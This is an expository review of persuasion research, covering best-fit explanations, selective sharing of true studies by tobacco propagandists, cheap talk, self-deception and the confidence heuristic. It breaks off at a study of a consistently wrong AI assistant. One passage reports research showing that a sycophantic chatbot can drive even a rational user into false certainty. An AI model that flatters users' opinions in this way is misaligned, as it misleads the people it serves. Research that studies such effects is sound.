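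A persuader can't make such a listener believe just anything. In another of their examples, Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and that in a given year a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns and a bad one a 25% chance. He therefore gives any fund a 35% chance of high returns, and when a fund has them, he puts the chance that it is good at 43%. Suppose a broker tells him that high returns prove a fund is good. If that were true, at most 20% of funds would have high returns. The claim makes the returns Pat saw less likely than his own view does, so he finds it too good to be true. The broker does better by saying that good funds always have high returns and that about 19% of bad ones do too. This makes high returns as likely as Pat's own view does, and it raises his estimate that the fund is good to 57%, enough to make him invest.

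The general limit in cases like this is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{data}, m) \leq \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{data} \mid d)},$$

which for Pat is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. The less likely the data are on the listener's own explanation, the further a persuader can move them. This helps to explain why knowing the true explanation may not protect people. Where chance plays a large part, as in financial markets, even the true explanation makes any particular record unlikely, and a persuader can offer a pattern where there is only noise.

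In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's formal model, the persuader knows the truth, but they point out that this makes no difference if he wants the same thing whatever the facts are, as an advertiser always wants to sell. Such a persuader would choose the same story whether or not he knew the facts, but he does need to know how the listener would explain the data without him.

Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to back the entrepreneur, another wants him to refuse, and the investor will consider any explanation. Each persuader has to offer a story that fits the record very well, which means one that says the record was bound to happen. The investor learns nothing from a record he thinks was bound to happen, so he goes back to the 50% he started with and ignores five real results. An honest adviser who admits that some of the data are noise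 is at a disadvantage against such stories. The model implies that this adviser might do better to argue for the right conclusion with a false explanation that fits the past more closely.

These results assume that listeners can't think of explanations themselves, don't discount what a biased speaker says and don't consider that he made up his story after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that their main results still held when listeners required a biased speaker's story to fit the data better. The assumption that listeners ignore a story's prior plausibility seems harder to defend, at least for stories as odd as the swapped coin.

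### Tests of the best-fit rule

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested the rule on 300 people, with no persuader involved. Two "robots" proposed different ways of filling bags A and B with purple and orange balls, and a random draw decided which proposal a computer used. The computer then picked a bag at random, drew a ball from it and asked participants how likely it was that the ball came from bag A. Participants saw both proposals, along with the correct answer under each.

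The right method is to combine the two robots' answers, giving more weight to the robot that made the observed colour more likely. People did this in only about 8% of guesses. Most often, in 33% of guesses, they adopted that robot's answer and ignored the other one. In another 18%, they gave the two answers equal weight, as if the ball's colour were no evidence of which robot had filled the bags. In 12%, they followed the robot that made the colour less likely, probably mostly by mistake.

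Relying on the best fit can lead people to the same conclusion whatever they see. One pair of proposals from the experiment works like this:

| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Robot 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

If the ball is purple, Robot 2's proposal fits better and implies an 83% chance of bag A, when the correct figure is 60%. If the ball is orange, Robot 1's proposal fits better and implies a 63% chance, when the correct figure is 43%. Someone who goes by fit will therefore favour bag A after either colour. In about half of the cases where Aina and Schneider could compare a participant's answers for both colours, both answers moved in the same direction, which no consistent use of Bayes' rule allows. A persuader who supplied both proposals could exploit this without knowing the ball's colour in advance.

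*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment in which people acted as advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The adviser sent the investor a message giving the year of the change and the company's chance of success before and after it. Investors earned more for an accurate estimate of the current chance. One third of advisers also earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, while each of the others earned more for either a high estimate or a low one. Advisers' messages moved investors' estimates in the direction that earned the adviser more, even when investors knew that the adviser had seen only the same ten years of data.

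In a further round, investors chose between the true process and an explanation that an adviser had written to compete with it. They chose the adviser's 49% of the time, but some of those advisers wanted the investor to be accurate, so the figure doesn't measure only successful deception. The experiment gives cleaner evidence on the effect of fit. When the researchers improved the fit of a rival explanation by changing only its account of the past, and not its claim about the future, investors became 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's version. The effect was modest, so investors clearly did not go by fit alone.

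People do seem good at rejecting explanations that contradict the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites experiments by Sandro Ambuehl and Heidi Thysen that found this, and uses them to justify a model in which even naive listeners reject causal stories that don't match what they can see. More sophisticated listeners in that model accept a story only if the data rule out every alternative, so they would reject the swapped-coin story.

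Neither main experiment tested whether people would believe something as far-fetched as the swapped coin. Aina and Schneider told participants in their main study that the two robots were equally likely to have filled the bags, and Barron and Fries drew the company's true history from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The experiments support the claim that people put too much weight on fit, but they don't show that people ignore prior plausibility.

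### True studies, selectively shared

A persuader can also mislead people by choosing which real evidence they see. Weatherall and colleagues based their model on the American tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

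In the model, treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$, so it is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it on $n$ patients and share their results with colleagues. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, giving B a 25% chance on average of being the better treatment, and follow only some of the scientists. A propagandist watches all the scientists and passes on to the policymakers every result that happens to favour A. He invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. All the policymakers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. On average, a policymaker's belief in B changes each round according to

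$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t,$$

where $Y_S$, the scientists' effect, is always above 1 and $Y_P$, the propagandist's effect, is always below 1. The researchers compare this to a tug of war.

A worked example shows how the propagandist can win. Suppose B works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients per round. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only a study's score, its successes minus its failures, matters. The average score is +1, but by chance about 26% of studies have more failures than successses, with an average score of about −3. Twenty scientists produce about five of these studies per round, so the propagandist can pass on a total of about −16. A policymaker who follows ten of the scientists gets +10 from them and −16 from him. After two average rounds, her belief in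 B has fallen from 25% to 3%. Without the propagandist, it would have risen to about 95%.

In the simulations too, the scientists settled on the truth under many settings while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they followed more scientists or if B was much better than A. Larger studies also helped, because they are less often wrong by chance. With B at 55%, about 13% of studies of 100 patients wrongly favor A, but fewer than one in a thousand studies of 1,000 patients do. Adding scientists to the field often didn't help policymakers who followed a fixed number of them, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to share.

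If the propagandist runs his own studies, he does best to make them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 failures. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B and leave him nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues concluded that sharing other people's results is often more effective than running his own studies, and is cheaper and less risky.

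The policymakers in this model are rational only in a limited sense, because they analyse each result correctly but ignore how it reached them. Suppose the policymaker in the worked case knew that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist forwarded every bad one. She would expect about ten bad studies if B were worse than A and about five if B were better, so receiving only five should increase her belief in B. The model's policymaker also counts some results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she counted each result once, she would need to follow 9 of the 20 scientists, instead of 16, to come out ahead on average. Weatherall and colleagues found that removing the double counting weakened the propagandist without changing the general pattern. They also accept that a model can't establish what happened with tobacco, though they think it strengthens the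 historical case that the campaign worked.

The tobacco industry also supported research that was true but irrelevant to the harms of smoking. It backed Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work linked asbestos to lung cancer, because other causes of cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. Irrelevant truths can weaken a justified belief. In an experiment reported in *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which of two possibilities was true, and some of the clues they saw carried no information either way. They should have ignored those clues, but often moved towards treating the two possibilities as equally likely. This happened most when the clues were part of a story, and almost never when the story included an explicit statement that there was no new information. In simulations, these shifts made beliefs less accurate and caused the kind of delay in decisions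 that the tobacco companies wanted.

A chatbot that favours its user's opinions may mislead the user in a similar way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modelled a perfectly rational user talking to such a chatbot and found that the user could become dangerously confident of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot was unable to make false claims, or when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

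### Errors made in good faith

Many people's first defence against persuasion is to ask what the speaker stands to gain. The economic theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that bring the sender no direct reward or penalty, explains why this can work. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and may want the receiver to do something other than what is best for the receiver. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two people's interests are, the more informative the reports can be.

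Suppose a doctor knows how much of a treatment a patient needs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every amount equally likely, but wants her to take 0.1 more than that. If she trusted exact figures, he would always exaggerate. She can, however, trust a report of just "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3. When she hears "low" she takes 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and when she hears "high" she takes 0.65. If she needs exactly 0.3, he wants her to take 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. If she needs any other amount, he prefers the dose she takes after an honest report. The patient loses detail but isn't fooled, because she has allowed for his motive.

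If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the receiver can believe everything, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that full honesty is a stable outcome. But the theory assumes that the sender knows the facts. Suppose the doctor is replaced by a kind friend who has no bias but whose estimates are always wrong by 0.3, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The patient checks the friend's motives, finds nothing wrong and follows the advice exactly. If the harm is the square of the error, the friend's advice causes an average harm of 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for the biased doctor's. With no advice, the patient could take 0.5 every time, for an average harm of 0.083, so the sincere friend's advice is slightly worse than none.

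The other mechanisms don't depend on bad motives either. A doctor who believed that cigarettes were harmless might have passed on every reassuring study and left out the rest because he thought they were flawed. Policymakers would have received the same evidence from him as from the tobacco industry, and would have found no tobacco money if they had checked his funding. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side. This never turned policymakers against the truth, but they accepted it much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

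Barron and Fries tested what happens when investors learn each adviser's incentives. Investors trusted advisers with a conflict of interest less, but on average their estimates came no closer to the truth. About 30% of the messages from those advisers were truthful, and investors couldn't tell which. Disclosure helped when the adviser had lied and seemed to hurt when the adviser had been honest, although the harm could have been due to chance. Investors got no feedback until the experiment ended, so they couldn't learn during it which explanations had been right.

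## Laboratory studies of confident, self-deceived and careless speakers

Checking an adviser's motives doesn't protect people from an adviser who believes his own false advice. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that this may be partly why people hold false beliefs. He and the psychologist William von Hippel later developed the idea into a theory that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. If they are right, wanting to persuade makes people worse judges of the truth, which in turn makes them more persuasive.

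### Self-deception as preparation for persuasion

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways self-deception could help someone persuade others. A liar has to keep two versions of the facts in mind, the one he believes and the one he is telling, which takes effort. That effort may also show, for instance if he is slow to come up with arguments. Someone who believes his own story avoids both problems. The theory predicts that people who expect to have to persuade others will look for evidence selectively, become more confident as a result, and then be more persuasive.

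Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied the link between confidence and persuasion in 73 first-year students at two London universities. Almost none had known anyone in their tutorial group before arriving three weeks earlier. After a tutorial, the students privately predicted the grade and rank that they and each of their classmates would get on the next assignment, and earned £1 for every prediction that was exactly right. The lecturer marked the assignments without knowing whose they were.

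Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves and underrate those who underrated themselves. After allowing for actual results, the correlation between self-ratings and classmates' ratings was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About six weeks later the figures were 0.40 and 0.47, even though classmates' grade predictions had become more accurate overall.

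These correlations can't show that self-deception fooled anyone. Suppose an able student hands in one bad essay. She and her classmates expected an A, but she gets a C. Lamba and Nityananda's measure counts her as self-deceived and her classmates as deceived, even though they all judged her ability correctly.

Two economists avoided this problem in a pair of experiments in Munich, with 688 people in total, by changing people's confidence at random. In the main experiment, 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" (other participants) that they had finished in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, and was paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Since half of each group finishes in the top two, the average estimate should have been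 50%. It was 62.0% among people who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the others.

That difference was fragile. Without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group, it would no longer have been statistically significant. But a follow-up with 400 new people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, put the combined effect at six percentage points, or about 0.31 standard deviations. (Two of these three had run the experiments.)

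Before the interviews, each would-be persuader saw a coloured ball that gave an unreliable hint about how they had done. The ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones for people in the top two, and from an urn with 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. So luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each person then sat opposite an employer and said one sentence giving their chance of being in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study their face.

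Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. About half of this effect came from the number people stated and half from how they came across. Once the economists accounted for confidence, the employers' estimates were not clearly related to who had done well. This is good evidence that sincere confidence persuades, but the gain from self-deception was small. Expecting to persuade raised confidence by six points, which at that rate would raise an employer's estimate by only about two.

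### One-sided searching

Soldà and colleagues studied where the extra confidence comes from. They gave 600 people a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and only afterwards learned that they could earn money for estimating their own score accurately. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Anyone who was only bluffing in the essay should have stopped exaggerating once they could earn money for accuracy.

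The people who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates than the others, by about 0.8 of a question relative to their real scores. This extra confidence made them more accurate about how many questions they had answered correctly, which both groups underestimated, but less accurate about how many other people they had beaten, which both groups overestimated. When Soldà and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions on average and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

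Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, people who were about to write the essay chose questions on which they had scored 80%, about the same as their score on the whole test. People whose first task was to be accurate looked for their own mistakes, choosing questions on which they had scored 67%. The prospect of persuading others online therefore seems mainly to have removed a useful habit of checking doubtful answers. In the laboratory, however, the future essay writers did flatter themselves, choosing questions that made their scores look 12 points better than they were.

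The evidence that this confidence made the essays more convincing is weaker. Among people who chose their own feedback, the effect on reviewers was not significant online, but it was significant in the laboratory and in the two samples combined. Also, people in the essay-first group stated their beliefs after writing, so writing a boastful essay may have made them more confident, rather than their confidence making the essay more convincing.

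### Debaters who come to believe their side

These experiments concern people's opinions of their own performance. A seller of herbal extracts has to persuade people about a product, so his beliefs about outside facts matter more. Schwardmann and colleagues studied such beliefs at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. A random draw decided which side of a motion each team argued, and the teams had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters privately estimated the probability that certain statements were true, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages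 for the UK.

Before the draw, the two sides held the same beliefs on average. After preparing, each side rated the statements that favored it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. The gap was still about 5 points after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and most of that remained the next day in the tournaments that checked. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side would win in other rooms, so they weren't simply trusting their own talent.

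The gap in factual beliefs was no smaller when the prize for accuracy was €50 instead of €5. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance. More experienced debaters showed about half the shift in factual beliefs but just as much in confidence. The judges, who were experienced debaters, predicted the bias reasonably well, so people in competitive debating seem to know about it and still show it.

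It is less clear whether believing their side helped debaters win. Those whose earlier beliefs matched the side they drew scored slightly better, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive. A simpler explanation for the shift than Trivers's is that debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and may not have allowed for having searched harder on that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. If so, self-deception may be partly a by-product of preparing a case.

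Whichever explanation is right, a person paid to argue for something tends to start believing it, so the difference matters little to the listener. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be why financial advisers invest their own money in the underperforming funds they earn commission on.

The effects are modest. Across three measures, the average effect at the competitions was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly due to journals preferring to publish striking results. They knew of only one exact replication in this literature, a 2019 repeat of a 1995 experiment on negotiating a settlement in a fictitious trial, and its effects were about half the original size. A gap of 7 points between two sides also means that fifteen minutes of preparation moved each side only 3 or 4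 points, which isn't enough to turn a doubter into a believer. Years spent arguing for the same product might do much more, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### How listeners respond to confidence

Paul Price and Eric Stone, the psychologists who named the confidence heuristic, showed students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, and most thought this adviser knew more, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*.

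The rule of thumb has some basis. In many studies of people who express their natural level of confidence, the confident ones are right more often, although the link can be weak. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) removed this link to see what listeners would do. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After a first guess, each participant got advice from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then change the guess. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five.

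Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far a participant moved towards the advice:

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has a score of 0.5.

When mistakes were this obvious, confidence made inaccurate advisers less credible. On a five-point credibility scale, participants gave them 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were hesitant. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they weren't. Persuasion depended on accuracy, with scores of 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no clear difference. But a score of 0.54 means that participants still moved more than half of the way towards advisers with a terrible record. They may have reasoned that someone who had seen the whole person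 must know something.

A further experiment with 377 people varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. In one condition this feedback was free, in another there was none, and in the third it cost one lottery ticket per photograph, when participants could win at most two on each.

| Feedback | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by hesitant advisers | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
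|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Large (0.82 against 0.53) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 against 0.79) |
| Costly | 0.77 | 0.54 | No clear effect |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and hesitant advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to whatever a confident adviser told them. They were more cautious when rating advisers' credibility, giving 3.54 to confident advisers whose record they couldn't see, compared with 4.41 for confident advisers they knew to be accurate.

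The costly condition is probably closest to ordinary life, where a patient could look up the trials of a herbal extract, but it would take an evening. Only 44% of participants paid for feedback at all. They paid an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was hesitant and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Among those who never paid, confident advisers scored 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42, while among those who paid, confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

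Confidence therefore protects a bad adviser because it makes people believe him and makes them less likely to check his claims. In the earlier example, a woman had to check an average of 30 of an unreliable seller's claims before her estimate of his accuracy fell to 50%. If she checked claims as often as these participants paid for feedback, she would hear roughly 95 claims from a hesitant seller before her estimate fell that far, and roughly 240 from a confident one.

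Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation involved little uncertainty. That makes sense, because a forecaster who claims to be certain about stocks shows ignorance of how they behave, while certainty about tomorrow's sunrise is reasonable.

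### Competition between advisers

Advisers can deliberately exaggerate their confidence without deceiving themselves. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) think overconfident advice partly reflects sincere overconfidence, but cite research suggesting that advisers also exaggerate knowingly because they expect to benefit. Van Zant (2021) noted that most research had studied how confidence affects the people seeking advice, leaving it unclear how much having an audience changes what advisers say.

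In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore tested whether competition would make advisers less overconfident, since customers could leave an adviser who exaggerates for one who doesn't. Advisers tried to sell their advice to other participants. They were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others.

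This is probably because customers compare advisers with each other before they can check any of them against the facts. An adviser who says "70%" loses business to one who says "90%", so they have a reason to say "95%" next time. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar "arms race" among politicians and warn that it can lead voters to elect incompetent leaders.

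Overconfident people can also do harm by speaking when they should let someone more skilful speak. Grabova (2023), in *Confidence and Communication*, studied a game in which two speakers both want to inform a listener, and the more skilful one should speak. A less skilful speaker who overestimates his ability may speak instead and leave the listener less well informed, even though nobody gains from a mistake.

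### Choosing the adviser who agrees with you

An adviser can win people over without seeming confident. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, gave 600 people in England and Wales ten questions about economics, each with two possible answers. After each answer, participants saw what two computerised advisers recommended. The Expert always gave the answer that most academic economists accept. The Populist gave whichever answer had been more popular with the public in a pilot study, which was correct on four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They saw no credentials, faces or expressions of confidence. At the end they chose one adviser to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 for choosing the Expert and £1.05 for choosing the Populist.

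In one group of 200 participants who got no other help, only 32.5% chose the Expert, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most participants chose the adviser who had agreed with them more often. Participants had answered more than five questions correctly on average, so most of them gave the task to an adviser who was worse at it than the average participant.

Much of this follows from misplaced confidence. On one question, participants were on average more than 80% sure of their answer, but fewer than 30% got it right. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that perfectly rational people with the participants' levels of confidence would have identified the Expert only 28.5% of the time. By this calculation, most of the participants who chose the Populist were reasoning sensibly from bad opinions.

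That excuse doesn't work for a second group of 200 participants, who were also told how many questions they had answered correctly. Suppose a woman in this group scored three out of ten, and had agreed with one adviser three times and with the other seven times. The Expert is always right, so she agreed with the Expert exactly as often as she was right, which means the Expert is the adviser she agreed with three times. Working this out takes no knowledge of economics, but only 42% of the group chose the Expert. Another 200 people were given the same puzzle with a stranger's answers, so they had no pride to protect, and only 34% of them chose the Expert. Vanity therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. People trust the adviser who agrees with them more often, which works well for anyone who already knows the subject, and most of them don't notice when it stops working.

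The experiment is limited because its Expert was right by definition and the Populist did well because popular opinion about these questions was mostly wrong. On subjects where the public is usually right, choosing the adviser who agrees with you would be a good strategy. But the Populist needed only a survey of what people already thought, not charm or knowledge of economics. In an earlier version of the experiment, *The expert and the charlatan*, some participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and their choices improved slowly and only in part. Free feedback may therefore work less well here than it did with the photographs, where a wrong guess about someone's weight was easy to recognise and gave people no reason to doubt their own opinions.

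### Whether careless persuaders are easy to fool

In three studies with 826 participants, Shane Littrell and colleagues found in 2021 that people who said they often bullshitted to impress or persuade others were more receptive to misleading claims than people who said they rarely did. This contradicts the saying that you can't bullshit a bullshitter. It fits Frankfurt's suspicion that bullshitting makes people worse judges of the truth, although we can't tell from this correlation whether the bullshitting or the gullibility came first.

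Littrell and colleagues measured how often people say they bullshit, not how convincing they are when they do it. John Petrocelli's comparison of bullshit with lies doesn't measure that skill either, because it tested only the effect of a label. To find out how common people like the tonic seller are, researchers would need to measure both how well the same people persuade others and how well they tell true claims from false ones.

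There are some hints about self-deceived persuaders. In Lamba and Nityananda's tutorial groups, students who overestimated their own grades also tended to overestimate their classmates' grades in the first week, with a correlation of 0.30. No such link appeared when they ranked people instead of grading them, and the link for grades had disappeared by the sixth week, perhaps because the students had got to know each other. At the online debating competitions, judges, who had no side to argue, answered the factual questions well enough to have a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. With €50 at stake, having a side to argue cost a debater about €2 on average, which is probably too little for anyone to notice.

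## Experiments on false claims and consistently wrong advisers

Most listeners in these experiments had little to judge by except a number, a face or a tone of voice. Someone who hears an argument can also check whether it makes sense. If people are good at checking arguments, a poor judge of truth will struggle to convince them even when nobody can look up the right answer.

### The case that people resist falsehoods

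The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not gullible and are, if anything, too hard to influence. Other people's interests rarely match our own, so our ancestors would have been badly harmed if they had believed whatever they heard. Mercier concludes that humans must have evolved ways of screening what others tell them, an ability known as epistemic vigilance.

The simplest way to judge a claim is to check whether it is plausible. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, people compare a claim with what they already believe, and are more likely to reject it the more it conflicts with those beliefs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses this to explain why people in experiments on advice tend to stick too closely to their own first opinion. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome this resistance.

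Checking plausibility protects only listeners whose existing beliefs are accurate. A patient who knows nothing about a herb has no belief that conflicts with what the seller tells her. If she wrongly thinks that natural remedies are always harmless, his pitch will seem more plausible than her doctor's warning. Mercier accepts this, and he thinks many false beliefs become popular because they fit mistaken intuitions, without help from a master persuader.

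Mercier and another cognitive scientist, Dan Sperber, also hold that people are lazy about their own arguments but strict about other people's. Trouche et al. (2016) tested this by having participants answer reasoning problems, justify their answers, and then judge what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems. One of those arguments was really the participant's own, and the researchers had changed the record so that the participant seemed to have given a different answer.

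Among participants who missed the trick, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second, as Business Insider reports. This raised the share with the correct answer from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. However, Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half of the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. They tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may mainly describe people who weren't paying much attention.

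A strict listener might also ignore the speaker's charm. Mercier and Sperber (2019) compare an argument to a mathematical proof, which convinces a competent audience just as well when a scoundrel presents it. They describe a preliminary test in which people judged equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect their judgements. They accept that trust may still affect how hard people try to understand an argument. People might therefore hear out a persuader they like but not one they dislike.

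According to Mercier and Sperber in ProSocial World (2018), members of a group begin by offering weak arguments for their own opinions, then accept each other's good arguments and reject the bad ones. A well-known puzzle shows why the correct answer often wins. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, blue and red. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. Many people choose the 8 and the blue card. The correct answer is the 8 and the red card, because an even number behind the red would break the rule, while nothing behind the blue could. Once one member of a group has explained this, the others can check it without trusting anyone.

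But an explanation of this kind can't show whether a herbal extract relieves arthritis. That takes a trial with many patients, and listeners have to trust whoever reports the trial.

Philosophers disagree about how well people choose whom to trust. *In Trust We Trust* acknowledges extensive evidence that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think. It argues that people must still choose whom to trust fairly well, since otherwise dishonest people would exploit them so often that trust would not survive. It adds that people are more careful when the stakes are high and when the speaker may want to deceive them. Such caution does little to protect people from a sincere adviser who is wrong.

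Mercier argues that a shopper who lets an advert decide between two nearly identical toothpastes isn't gullible, because the choice hardly matters to her. A critic in *Book Review* agrees, but says that responding to such small cues still gives manipulators an opportunity.

### Messages written to be true or false

If Mercier is right, false messages should persuade less well than true ones. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 4,607 participants. Writers tried to persuade readers of a claim in two of the experiments and to attract attention in the other two. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). People wrote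 the messages in two of the experiments, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote them in the other two. A separate group of people then rated the messages.

Messages meant to be true were more persuasive in all four experiments, and readers were more willing to share them. False messages often made readers believe the claim less than before. Writers who were free to choose mostly stayed close to the truth. Bending the truth to attract attention didn't make readers more interested in sharing the message. An early version of the paper, *Truth Wins*, concluded that truth wins in the marketplace of ideas. The evidence better supports the published version's narrower conclusion that truth has a competitive edge.

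This result is less informative about poor judges of truth than it first seems, because Fay and colleagues classified messages as true or false by what the writer believed. A writer who sincerely thought that a herb cured arthritis would have been following the instructions for a true message. The experiments therefore show that people argue better when they use information they believe, an advantage that a sincere but mistaken person also has.

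*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* compared true and false statements about the climate. In nearly 41,000 ratings, people agreed less with the false statements and found them less persuasive. Rhetorical techniques made much less difference than whether a statement was true, and on average they slightly reduced agreement. But many people already know something about climate change, so participants could have recognised some of the false statements from memory.

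Telling the truth helped speakers much less when viewers had no way to check the story. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one describing a real news event and the other, in most cases, an event they had made up. The students could earn $10 for a video if a viewer believed it. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers, who earned money for guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones.

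This mistaken faith in the truth seems to keep some people honest, because they expect to fail if they lie. In a further experiment, students chose whether to record a true or a false video and could earn twice as much for a false one. When they had to convince a viewer to get the money, 67% still chose to tell the truth. When they got the money whether or not anyone believed them, only 19% did. The fear of being an unconvincing liar would not deter someone who believes their own false claim.

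The largest body of evidence concerns news. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. In the studies with data on individuals, about 80% of people rated true news higher on average. People also doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news, as Mercier would expect. Even so, they gave false stories an average accuracy rating of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for true ones.

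Fact-checkers had already picked out most of the false stories in these studies, which probably made them easier to spot. Three of the articles took headlines automatically from news sites as they appeared. People in those studies were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. Pfänder and Altay also note that asking people to rate accuracy may make them think about it more than they normally would.

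A persuader can also succeed without saying anything false. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment with AI-written material, in which false information changed opinions no more than facts chosen to favour one side. A reader who could spot every false sentence would still have no defence against being misled by selected facts.

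### An adviser who is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments that let listeners learn over several conversations what kind of adviser they were dealing with. None of the studies above did this.

They used 30 questions, each with two possible answers, that people often get wrong. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its volume once it sinks. In a pilot study, 19% of people got this right. The average across all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

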